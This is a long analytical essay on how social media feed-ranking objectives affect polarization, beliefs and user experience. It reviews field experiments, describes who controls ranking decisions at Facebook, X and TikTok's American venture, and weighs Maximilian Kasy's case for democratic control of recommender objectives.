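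This account fits the evidence, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The researchers didn't switch anyone's algorithmic feed on at random and then off again to see whether their views returned. The people who had chosen the chronological feed were also older, better educated and more interested in hard news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they can't rule out unmeasured ones, such as how much people like to control what they read. Most participants also self-reported whether they had kept to the assigned feed.

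We can't tell from the experiment why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. The weights Twitter published in 2023 were for actions such as replies and reposts, and none was for a post's politics. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the shift may be a by-product of ranking by engagement, because the most engaging political posts on X at that time happened to be conservative. The same objective could push people to the left on another network or in another country. Gauthier and colleagues add that the results may depend on the platform owner's preferences. They ran the study after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump.

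### Feeds designed to reduce hostility

A chronological feed has no objective beyond recency. Other researchers have written new objectives aimed at a particular social outcome and tested those.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model marked political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. Such posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another, in both cases for a week. Each group had its own comparison group with an unaltered feed.

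People who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the thermometer, and people who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

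The two changes had roughly equal and opposite effects, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But each estimate is imprecise. The confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice as large as reported. A week is also too short to show whether the change in warmth lasts.

Engagement fell little, if at all. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an early version of the paper, reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the published version reports that people with the less hostile feed spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts. In the early version, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no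 more than moderate ones. An engagement objective might therefore promote hostility mainly by promoting political posts in general.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied one of the five algorithms, or none, to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans. Several of the algorithms use bridging, which means favouring posts that normally opposed groups both approve of, or posts with qualities thought to win such approval.

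| Algorithm | What it did to the feed | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No significant change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | Fell by 0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | No significant change |
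| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | No significant change |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources of varied politics | Fell by 0.044 standard deviations |

Across all five algorithms, polarization fell by a very small amount, 0.027 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with an altered feed would be less polarized than a randomly chosen person without one about 50.8% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. On the thermometer, the gap between the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side, which not everyone would count as an improvement. We can't tell from the experiment which algorithm is best, because the differences between them were within the margin of error.

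Trust in other people rose slightly, by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence.

Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and time on Reddit by about 12, while time on X rose by about 19. The rise on X is more surprising, because changing a ranking that already kept people there as long as possible should reduce the time they spend. Either X had not found that ranking, or it was pursuing another goal. The researchers say in their announcement, Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, that they don't know why the platforms differed.

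Participants also reported slightly worse experiences. The survey asked whether they had recently learned something useful on each platform, felt a meaningful connection with someone, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. An index of the answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added or substituted posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow, and news can be depressing. The version that moved bridging posts up and toxic ones down lowered polarization with no significant effect on this index.

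The main weakness is the high dropout rate. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and only 3,739 answered the last survey. People left at similar rates whichever feed they had, so the comparison between groups is probably fair, but those who stayed may not resemble ordinary users. The extension also worked only on computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. A platform that changed its phone app as well might see larger effects.

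### Beliefs about other people and about facts

A feed can also mislead people about how their fellow citizens behave, even if their own opinions stay the same. The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so William Brady and colleagues could write their own algorithms to compare. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, they assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds. One was chronological, and another ranked posts by predicted engagement. The third, called "diversified extremity", showed more constructive posts, fewer toxic ones, and fewer from the most prolific accounts.

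After the election, the engagement feed contained nearly 80% more moral outrage than the chronological one, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. People using the engagement feed came to think their network was more hostile to the other party, and they became less accurate about what others considered acceptable to post. But they didn't post, like or share differently. The research paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, reports no detectable change in how extreme their own views were.

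The diversified feed reduced outrage and toxicity, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. It improved people's sense of what others found acceptable but did not significantly change how much hostility they perceived. Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers built the engagement algorithm to imitate those on large platforms, so the size of these effects might be quite different on X or Facebook.

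The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes an experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues that tested whether the ranking of posts affects how accurate people's beliefs are. They had 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, vote on 72 short posts arguing about topics such as religion and social media regulation. They then asked 1,000 others for their beliefs on the same topics, showed each person three of the posts, and asked again. They chose the three posts either at random or by one of four measures: total engagement, approval from the person's own political side, approval from both sides, or how much a post was expected to improve the group's accuracy.

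Ranking by approval from the person's own side left people with the most polarized and least accurate beliefs of all five methods. Bridging brought liberals and conservatives closer together on some topics, and the ranking designed for accuracy improved accuracy. People rated the feed that misled them most as more "insightful", so a platform that replaced clicks with satisfaction surveys would not have noticed the problem. However, the experiment was a single session with three posts, and people may weigh a handful of arguments in a survey more carefully than they read a real feed.

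### When everyone's feed changes

Each of these experiments changed the feeds of at most a few thousand people on any one platform, and some did not change feeds on a real platform at all. If a company changed its ranking for everyone, users would also affect each other's feeds, and the people who make content would adapt.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) studied how users affect each other's feeds. Participants chose articles from a ranked list of news and could "highlight" the ones they clicked on, much as they might like or share a post. Each click raised an article's popularity score by 1, and a highlight added a further η, the bonus the platform gives to active engagement. The next visitors saw a list sorted by the updated scores.

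In a first experiment, people with more extreme views highlighted more often. Suppose moderates highlight 2% of the articles they click on and extreme readers highlight 10%. With no bonus for highlights, a hundred clicks from either group add 100 to the scores. With η, the bonus per highlight, set at 100, a hundred clicks by moderates add 300 and a hundred by extreme readers add 1,100. Extreme readers' favourites then rise up the list, where moderates see and click on them more.

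The researchers then compared a neutral ranking with one that had a large bonus and separate lists for the left, centre and right. With the second ranking, people chose more extreme articles, and left and right moved further apart in what they read. The experiment used a simple ranking and measured only what people read, not what they came to believe. But it shows an effect that builds up from one visitor to the next, which an experiment that changes one person's feed at a time would miss.

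Content creators' reactions are harder to study. Milli and colleagues note that Meta's experiments couldn't detect whether ranking changes what people write. Stray and colleagues expect such reactions to strengthen their results, because politicians and journalists would write more constructively if constructive posts reached more people.

Creators could exploit a new objective just as they exploited clicks. The researchers preparing the Prosocial Ranking Challenge planned to reward nuance, but dropped the idea after finding that their software mostly responded to a comment's length. If a platform had used that software to rank comments, writers would soon have learned to pad them. To measure how creators adapt, a company would have to change the ranking for a whole country or language for a year or more, and compare it with a similar country or language where the ranking stayed the same.

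### Harm from the algorithm and gains from a better one

To show that the algorithm causes harm, researchers have to compare the present feed with what would have happened without it, but to show that a different objective would do better, they have to compare the present feed with a particular replacement.

Meta's experiments tested several replacements, from a chronological feed to one with fewer posts from like-minded sources, and none made people measurably less polarized. These results don't rule out that the algorithm did harm in earlier years, or that an untested replacement would reduce polarization. Gauthier and colleagues come closer to testing whether an algorithm does harm, since they started with people who weren't using one. They show that it influenced opinions, but this is harmful only if the new opinions are worse or if a private company should not have that influence.

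Changing how a feed is ranked could reduce polarization even if the current ranking didn't make it worse. For example, adding reliable news might reduce hostility that people had picked up from television. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is evidence that some rankings lead to less polarization than the current ones.

The studies' findings also differ less than their headlines suggest. Cunningham's upper limit for the effect of Meta's changes was 0.03 standard deviations, and the average effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was 0.027, so the Meta experiments could have missed an effect of that size. The effects of redesigned feeds on political attitudes seem to be real but small, at least over a few months and for individuals. Other ways of reducing hostility, such as showing people a video or arranging a conversation, move the thermometer by 5.4 points on average, according to a review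 that Stray and colleagues cite. But they reach few people and the effect may not last, whereas a platform can change its ranking for everyone and leave it in place.

How much a platform loses depends heavily on what replaces its engagement ranking. Removing the ranking altogether reduced the time volunteers spent on Facebook by a fifth, while the redesigned rankings changed daily use by seconds. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the browser extensions didn't change what people saw on their phones. They are still evidence against the idea that any move away from pure engagement would ruin the business.

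The experiments can't determine how much of one outcome is worth giving up for another. Add News reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations and worsened people's reported experience by 0.068. A company that cares mainly about its users' experience would reject that change, and a public broadcaster might accept it, even if both accepted the same results.

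## Who sets the objective

Whether a feed like Add News reaches the public depends on who decides if less polarization is worth a slightly worse experience for users. In a large company, several people take part in that decision, and most of them work towards goals chosen by someone above them.

### How a ranking change gets approved

An engineer or data scientist usually starts by proposing a new signal or weight. The team tests it on a random share of users, and managers compare the results with the launch metrics and guardrails. If one important number rises and another falls, the decision moves up to someone with authority over both.

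Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel of The New York Times described one such test in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020). Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and a team trained a model to predict which posts people would call bad. When the team moved those posts down the feed, people saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker version, which left more of the posts in view. Visits didn't fall, and Facebook approved it.

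The team wrote in its summary that the fall in visits was the reason for trying something else. The engineers chose the weights, but only from those that kept people coming back, because the company treated visits as a measure of success. Frances Haugen told the US Senate in 2021 that at Facebook "the metrics make the decision". She added that letting the metrics decide was itself a decision, and that Mark Zuckerberg was responsible for it.

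Zuckerberg decided some conflicts himself, including the one over the 2020 reshare proposal. Hagey and Horwitz reported in The Wall Street Journal that Facebook had already stopped favouring civic and health posts likely to be reshared in chains, after tests showed that the change reduced false content. Zuckerberg was open to testing it on other subjects, but not to launching it if it would materially reduce "meaningful social interactions".

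Facebook did accept the proposal to stop rewarding angry reactions, a change that had no recorded effect on how active people were. It weakened or limited the other two proposals, which risked lowering its metrics. These are only three cases, all from leaked documents, so they can't show how often Facebook gave up engagement to reduce harm.

### Votes and owners

Zuckerberg has the final say at Meta because some of its shares carry ten votes and others carry one. If one person holds 13 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the other 87 shares carry one vote each, that person has 130 of the 217 votes, or 60%. Zuckerberg's position is similar, with about 13% of the shares and 61% of the votes in 2025. He could defeat a proposal to change what the feed maximises even if every other shareholder backed it. The US Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government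 Devices Act* (2026) uses him to illustrate what it means to own a company.

Twitter used to have one vote per share, which gave outside investors more influence. In early 2020 Elliott Management, a hedge fund that owned about 4% of the company, pressed for a new chief executive. Jack Dorsey kept the job, but Elliott influenced the company's aim without changing any ranking weights itself. Twitter gave the fund a board seat and announced a goal of increasing daily users by at least 20% a year.

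Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and made himself its only director. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton described one result in Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system for showing you all his tweets first* (2023). On the day of the Super Bowl in February 2023, a post by Musk got about 9 million views while a similar one by President Biden got about 29 million. Musk's cousin messaged Twitter's engineers at 2:36 the next morning, and about 80 people worked on the problem. By that afternoon, according to the article, they had changed the code to let Musk's posts past the usual filters and to multiply their scores by 1,000. A post by Musk that had scored a hundredth as much as its rivals would then score ten times as much.

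Musk denied that Twitter had boosted his posts above normal levels, and said six months of figures for his likes and views proved it. Platformer relied on unnamed staff. It had also reported that, days earlier, Musk fired an engineer who suggested his views were falling because the public was losing interest in him. If these accounts are right, the engineers knew how to change the ranking but had no power to refuse to do it.

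Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic looked for a later boost to Musk's posts in *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X* (2024). From about 13 July 2024, the day Musk endorsed Donald Trump, views of his posts rose by 138% and reposts by 238%. A gunman had shot Trump that day, so ordinary interest in the news could explain part of the rise. The researchers also couldn't inspect X's systems. Musk still controls X, which he merged into his AI company, xAI, in 2025. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in early 2026.

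### Who controls TikTok's American feed

It is harder to say who decides at TikTok, because several companies now run parts of the American service. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the American business or lose access to app stores and web hosting in the United States. A joint venture took over in January 2026. It has 82 million daily users and licenses a copy of TikTok's algorithm from ByteDance, which still owns the intellectual property, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok and China's Digital Platforms* (2026).

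The venture set out the division of work in an announcement published by Silver Lake, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established*.

| Part of the system | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Ownership of the original algorithm | ByteDance |
| Retraining, testing and updating the algorithm on American data | The joint venture |
| Storage of the data and the algorithm | Oracle, an American software company |
| Review of the source code | The joint venture, with Oracle's help |
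| Rules on what users may post | The joint venture |
| Advertising and online shopping | American subsidiaries of TikTok's global business |
| The value of a like, a comment or a minute of viewing | Not stated |

Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each own 15% of the venture. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law would treat the venture as under foreign control. It is still the largest single shareholder, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance to Have Largest Single Stake in New TikTok US Security JV*. Fortune (2025) reported from an internal memo that affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors would hold another 30.1%. Those investors include American firms with interests of their own, so the two stakes together don't give ByteDance half the votes. TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, has one of the seven seats on the board.

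The last row of the table matters most for the objective. In the formula from the 2021 leak, TikTok multiplied the predicted chance of each action by a value, V. Retraining on American data changes the predictions, such as how likely a viewer in Ohio is to like a cooking video, but not V, unless somebody also decides that likes or viewing time should count for more or less. A completely retrained algorithm could therefore have the same objective as the old one.

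ByteDance also has a financial interest in that objective. Its companies will keep running the advertising, according to the Center for American Progress' *The TikTok Deal Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, and Fortune (2026) expected the venture to continue bringing ByteDance meaningful revenue. ByteDance can gain when Americans spend longer on the app, even if it has no part in setting the weights.

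The arrangement's legality is disputed. The 2024 law bans any "cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" between ByteDance and the American business. President Trump determined that the deal complied. Markey (2026), a Democratic senator who had opposed the law, told the venture in a letter that the licence was exactly the kind of continuing relationship Congress had meant to end. He asked whether ByteDance had handed over the code once or still supervised it, and which models the venture would retrain.

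Markey also doubted that reviewing the code would reveal manipulation. The government had earlier put TikTok's code at about two billion lines, and Oracle had estimated that a review would take three years. A reviewer who finished would still have to distinguish an ordinary commercial adjustment from a political one, and both might look like a small change to a weight.

In July 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the venture operates independently and has revised the algorithm. The office relied on a letter from the venture's own general counsel, so its opinion isn't independent evidence of who makes the decisions. The White House budget director then allowed TikTok back on government devices (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*). Two investors in TikTok's competitors and an anonymous former employee are challenging the deal in a federal appeals court. They allege that ByteDance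 can still push propaganda to American users and take their data (Tan, Reid and Doe, 2026, *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition*), but no court has yet established this.

The venture formally has the authority to train the American feed, using technology that ByteDance owns. Outsiders still don't know who decides how much weight the feed gives to viewing time.

### Pressure from outside

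Companies also respond to people outside these meetings. Kasy argues that firms mainly pursue profit, so outsiders change what firms do by changing what is profitable, through strikes, boycotts, bad publicity, lawsuits or taxes.

Advertisers choose part of the ad system's objective, because each one names the action it will pay for. They have no such choice over the feed, and can only threaten to leave. More than 1,000 advertisers joined a boycott of Facebook in July 2020 over hate speech, but the company had so many other customers that its revenue for that quarter was still 22% higher than a year earlier. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, said in July 2023 that its advertising revenue had fallen by about half, but he was willing to accept the loss. When more advertisers left that November, he said publicly that he hoped they would stop advertising.

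Creators mostly react to an objective. After Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, a Polish political party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to go from half negative posts to 80% negative, according to an internal report described by Hagey and Horwitz. Famous creators can sometimes push back. In July 2022, Kim Kardashian and Kylie Jenner shared a complaint that Instagram was copying TikTok, and within days Instagram cut back recommended posts from strangers. The cut was temporary, and Zuckerberg had told investors that same week that he expected the share of recommended content to more than double by the end of 2023.

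The model learns from users' behaviour, but the company decides which behaviour counts as success. If people start sending more posts to friends, X's predictions will change, but the weight of 5 on a direct message will stay the same unless X changes it. Users can also leave, and companies watch closely for that. But someone who leaves alone gives up contact with everyone who stays, so dissatisfaction has to be widespread or intense before many people leave.

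App stores can shut a network out of most phones, and so far they have used this power to control content and data more than ranking. Apple threatened to remove Facebook's apps in 2019 because people were using them to sell domestic workers. Facebook hurriedly took down the offending posts but didn't have to change what its feed maximised.

Governments can also apply pressure through app stores. The TikTok law set fines of up to $5,000 per user for companies that kept the app available, as Savage reported in The New York Times. With 170 million American users, the theoretical maximum was $850 billion, far more than any app store could earn from TikTok. The Justice Department later assured Apple in writing that it had broken no law and could continue to carry the app. The government could thus force a change of ownership and then decide how strictly to enforce the law. But the law left the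 new owners to decide what the feed should maximise.

### The means of prediction

In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, Kasy (2026) argues that whoever controls the inputs to an AI system sets its objective, and that this is why so few people make that choice. These inputs are data, computing power, expertise and energy, which he calls the means of prediction, after Marx's means of production. He told the Stone Center (2025), a research centre on inequality in New York, that engineers' good intentions are not enough, because a company such as Facebook ultimately aims to make a profit by selling ads.

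He gives two main reasons why control of these inputs is concentrated. One is the cost of accurate prediction. Kasy cites a formula that researchers at Google DeepMind fitted to language models:

average error = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, and A and B are constants. E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and the dataset became. Halving the last term takes about 12 times as much data, and halving the middle term takes a model about 8 times as large. Doing both takes roughly 90 times as much computing if the model goes through the data once. Few organisations can pay for that, and Kasy argues that clever design alone can't make up the difference.

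The same formula suggests that smaller rivals have some hope of competing. A company with a twelfth of the data has only twice as much error from limited data, and it may not need the best predictions to run a good feed. But the formula describes language models, and the figures for a recommender could be quite different.

Kasy's other reason is that people join a network because others are already on it. He calls large platforms "artificial natural monopolies", because they could let users contact people on rival services, as phone companies do, but choose not to. Controlling their own data doesn't give users much power either. The model learns general patterns, so if one person withholds their records, it can still predict their behaviour from what similar people did.

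People and companies can have access to these inputs without controlling the objective. Netflix rents much of its computing from Amazon, which runs a competing video service, but Amazon doesn't choose what Netflix recommends. Oracle stores TikTok's American data, and Twitter's engineers had the expertise to rank its posts, but this didn't give either of them the right to set the objective. Kasy's claim works better if "control" means the legal right to decide how the inputs are used, which usually comes from ownership and votes.

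The inputs also don't determine which objective the owner chooses. YouTube had much the same data and servers just before and just after it switched from clicks to watch time in 2012. Twitter published two different sets of weights within days in 2023. X now gives its largest positive weight to copying a link, while TikTok's leaked formula included viewing time as a full term. Profit doesn't explain every choice either, since multiplying the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000 had no obvious commercial purpose.

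The social network Bluesky shares some of the inputs to ranking by publishing a live stream of users' posts, likes and follows. Anyone can write a program that reads the stream and returns an ordered list of posts, which Bluesky's app displays as a feed. An outsider can therefore choose a feed's objective without owning a social network, as William Brady and colleagues did for their experiment. Bluesky is much smaller than X or TikTok, with about 40 million registered accounts in late 2025, and the company still designs the Discover feed that it offers to new users.

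This is evidence for Kasy's view that access to data matters, because Bluesky's openness lets outsiders compete over the ranking. Someone building a Bluesky feed can use public records to rank posts by likes or by approval from opposing groups, but they couldn't reproduce TikTok's formula, because the public stream doesn't include how long each person watches a video.

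## The argument for democratic control, premise by premise

Kasy's account of who controls the data and computing power explains why a few owners choose the objective. It doesn't show that anyone else should. Kasy argues for that separately, in his 2024 paper and in a 2025 book, *The Means of Prediction*. The paper sets out most of the steps as premises and adds one about profit later on. Put in order, the argument is:

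1. Recommender and advertising systems maximise a measurable objective.
2. People want different things, so every choice of objective leaves some people better off and others worse off.
3. To judge a choice for society as a whole, someone has to weigh those gains against those losses.
4. Owners who seek profit will not do this weighing on everyone's behalf.
5. The people affected should therefore share control of the objective.

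The four premises are not enough to establish the conclusion. If owners weigh people's interests badly, something should change, but the remedy could be a tax, a lawsuit or an expert regulator. Kasy also has to show that democratic control would work better than those remedies, or that it is worth having for its own sake.

### Objectives, winners and losers

Kasy describes AI systems as maximising a single measurable objective, but large platforms combine a ranking score, later adjustments, launch metrics and guardrails. The argument still holds, because people at the company choose all of these, but having several components makes public control harder. If citizens voted on the weights in the ranking score and the company kept its old launch metrics, engineers could still reject every later change that reduced the time people spent on the platform.

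Kasy himself points out a more serious difficulty. A system does not account for consequences that nobody measures, and this does more damage the better the system is at maximising. He concludes that in some settings we may need to do without powerful optimisation. A public body would face the same problem. If it wanted the feed to produce well-informed citizens, it would have to choose a numerical measure of how well informed they are, and publishers would learn to raise that number.

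The premise about winners and losers conflicts with a common view among engineers, that most harm comes from badly specified objectives and that fixing them helps everyone. In his 2026 restatement, Kasy replies that AI systems usually cause controversy because people disagree about the objective, even when the system achieves it. Each view fits some cases. Hardly anyone had reason to object when Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions, but the Add News feed reduced polarization while making users' experience somewhat worse.

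The conflict is unavoidable for people who post, because only one post can be at the top of a feed. The political theorist Ugur Aytac argues in *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* that even a feed that exactly mirrored users' existing interests would not be neutral. It would give little visibility to minority opinions, which need an audience to become majority opinions.

Libertarians reject the premise about weighing gains against losses. In their view, an outcome is just if it results from private property, contracts and voluntary exchange, whatever it does to people's welfare. Because the company owns its servers and users accepted its terms, they see no need to weigh the effects. Kasy acknowledges that his framework excludes this position. He also excludes the view that great art or science matters even if no individual benefits, which some defenders of public broadcasting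 might hold.

No experiment can settle a disagreement of that kind, but the facts affect how much the libertarian argument covers. A user's consent can justify what a feed does to that user, but not harm to people who never signed up, such as a family whose neighbours have come to believe a false rumour about them. A libertarian could reply that only a violation of rights, such as defamation, calls for a remedy, and that most influence on other people's opinions violates nobody's rights.

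### Whether dissatisfied users can leave

Kasy assumes that companies mainly seek profit, a premise he says mainstream economists and their left-wing critics share. Some owners also have other aims, as Twitter's reported boost to Musk's posts suggests. But an owner pursuing personal aims has no more reason than a profit-seeking one to weigh everyone's interests.

A profit-seeking company can serve people well if they are free to go elsewhere. A baker who cares only about money has to bake decent bread when there is another bakery across the road. Defenders of the market say the same pressure applies to feeds, and people who keep using one must be getting more from it than they give up.

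In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this inference with more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023. They first asked how much money a student would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked the same question, supposing that the other participating students at the university had also been offered money to deactivate. Finally, they asked whether the student would pay, or would want to be paid, to have all the participants deactivate, themselves included. The researchers told students that they would later pick an amount at random and offer it only to someone whose answers implied they would accept, so a student who exaggerated could miss a deal they wanted.

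| Average for current users, over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Value of keeping their account while others keep theirs | $55 | $47 |
| Value of keeping it when others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Value of everyone, including them, keeping their accounts | −$24 | −$6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. The researchers call this a product market trap, in which people use something they wish did not exist because being left out would be worse. Their model connects the two figures:

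value of having an account = value of the platform existing − value of being left out

Taking the averages at face value, a student who is left out while everyone else uses TikTok is $79 worse off than on a campus without it. Joining reduces that loss to $24. An ordinary measure of consumer benefit would include the $55 improvement but not the $24 loss that remains. For Instagram, the loss from being left out is $53.

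Among users who wished the platform did not exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) describes a related model of how such traps form. People who gain status from being visible join early, and their arrival makes it costly for reluctant people to stay away. (UNSW quotes figures of $59 and $28 for TikTok, which come from an earlier draft of the experiment.)

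The researchers ran the same test on map apps to check that students weren't simply hostile to phones or technology companies. The average student placed a positive value on everyone having these apps, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

The result may not hold for other people. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people who volunteer for a break may be unusually keen to take one. But the averages may also understate the trap, because students in the Instagram study thought there was only about a 45% chance that the mass deactivation would happen, and those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence.

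*Product market traps in social media* (2026), the researchers' later summary, reports that 60% of TikTok users would pay for everyone on campus to leave the app for four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Some people may want a shared break without wanting the app abolished. The summary also discloses that some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

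The experiment undermines the claim that people who stay must be better off because the platform exists. It is much weaker evidence about what a feed should maximise, because the students were valuing a whole platform. TikTok might be just as hard to quit while others stay on it if it ranked videos by some other measure. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that ranking could make leaving harder by favouring posts that people would feel left out for not having seen, but they didn't test this. They point out that companies can also raise demand by making the platform worse for people without accounts. TikTok hides comments from them, for instance, and X hides full threads.

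### Why individual consent to data collection falls short

Kasy argues that people also can't control what these systems do by exercising rights over their own data. The European Union's main privacy law lets people withhold their records, have them deleted or share them in return for a service, but a model can learn the same patterns from other people's records.

His example is a health insurer that wants to predict a disease from publicly available facts about people. Suppose it pays 1,000 volunteers $50 each for their medical records and finds a pattern. It then raises premiums by $200 for each of the 20,000 customers who fit that pattern. The volunteers receive $50,000 in total, while the high-risk customers pay an extra $4 million. Most of those customers never shared anything.

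Even a high-risk volunteer has reason to take the money. If she refuses, the insurer learns the same pattern from the other 999 and she loses $200, compared with $150 if she accepts. Every volunteer can reason this way, although the high-risk customers as a group would be better off if all the volunteers refused. Economists call this a data externality.

Better privacy protection doesn't solve the problem. The strictest widely used standard is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect what comes out of a database:

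P(a given result with your record) / P(the same result without it) ≤ e^ε

Under differential privacy with ε set at 0.1, contributing your data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so you have almost no reason to fear contributing. But Kasy notes that machine learning works nearly as well under this rule, because it relies on patterns across many people rather than on any one person's data. An insurer could protect every volunteer's privacy and still raise the same premiums.

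Data externalities can also be good. Low-risk customers might pay less for insurance, and a newcomer to a music app gets decent suggestions because other people shared data about their tastes. Kasy argues that individuals deciding separately can't weigh these effects against each other, so the people affected need a collective say over what data companies collect.

This is a good argument for some kind of collective decision, but it doesn't determine which kind. A legislature could protect the patients in his example by banning insurers from basing premiums on disease risk. That would be a democratic decision about one use of a prediction, and the insurer would still control its data and its other objectives.

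### What shared control would be for

People who want democratic control give different reasons for it, and each reason depends on different evidence. One reason is welfare: if profit and social benefit diverge, a body that answers to everyone affected might choose a better objective. Researchers would have to show both that the present objective does more harm than some alternative and that a public body would choose that alternative. There is some evidence for the first claim, such as the small fall in polarization when researchers redesigned people's feeds, but much less for the second. If companies weighed people's interests better than parliaments or citizens' panels did, the welfare argument would favour leaving companies in charge.

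A second reason is self-determination. Kasy holds that being able to determine our own fate is a goal in itself, and that in an interdependent society nobody can do it alone. He thinks it is largely an accident of history that people expect democracy in politics but accept rule by owners in the economy.

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) gives a fuller account of what is wrong with unshared power. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs and desires. A platform can do all of these things. It can ruin a business by ranking it lower in search results, remove an option by deleting a button, and influence beliefs through its recommendations. Lazar argues that such power is suspect because it exposes people to wrongful interference, places some people above others, and stops a society from shaping its own common life.

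Lazar argues that this power should be justified rather than abolished, because people gain too much from the services. In his view, good results aren't enough to justify it. Those in charge must also follow a fair procedure and have the authority to decide. By this standard, an owner who ranked posts wisely and kindly would still fall short, as a benevolent dictator does. *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City* (Jørgensen, 2023) similarly treats platform design as a form of governance that needs limits on both its aims and its procedures. In an earlier article, Aytac says that social media companies dominate citizens, because the companies can interfere arbitrarily with how people take part in politics.

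The argument from self-determination doesn't depend on proof that feeds make people worse off, but it does need evidence that platforms' power is substantial and hard to avoid. Nobody demands a vote on the layout of a small hobby forum. Experiments conflict on how substantial that power is. Changing the feed shifted the opinions of some X users but had no measurable effect on Facebook users' attitudes.

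It is easier to show that platforms have power over who gets seen than that they have power over opinions. Aytac cites an estimate that Facebook and Google supplied about 70% of the traffic that news websites received from other sites in 2017. In 2016, Facebook had sharply reduced the visibility of news outlets by favouring posts from friends and family. This evidence is old, but it shows how one company's ranking decision could affect an entire industry.

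Self-determination can also be an argument against collective control. Someone who is outvoted on what their own feed should show has lost a choice, even if the vote was fair. A feed affects both its user and other people, so it is hard to apply the obvious compromise of letting individuals decide what mainly affects them and deciding together on what affects everyone. If I choose a feed full of attacks on my political opponents, my choice also affects them if it changes how I treat them.

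The third reason is social usefulness. Skilled engineers, large datasets and powerful computers now go into predicting clicks, and they could perhaps do something that people value more. Kasy's work supports this only indirectly. His 2026 paper describes how the race to build ever larger language models has consumed billions of dollars and much energy and fresh water, and has crowded out non-commercial research, but most of that spending has little to do with feeds or ads.

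What advertisers pay can overstate the benefit to society, which weakens the market defender's reply that companies pay these engineers well because advertisers value the results. Suppose two pizzerias in the same town each spend $1,000 on better-targeted ads and end up with the same customers as before. The platform earns $2,000, and the town gains only whatever useful information the ads contained.

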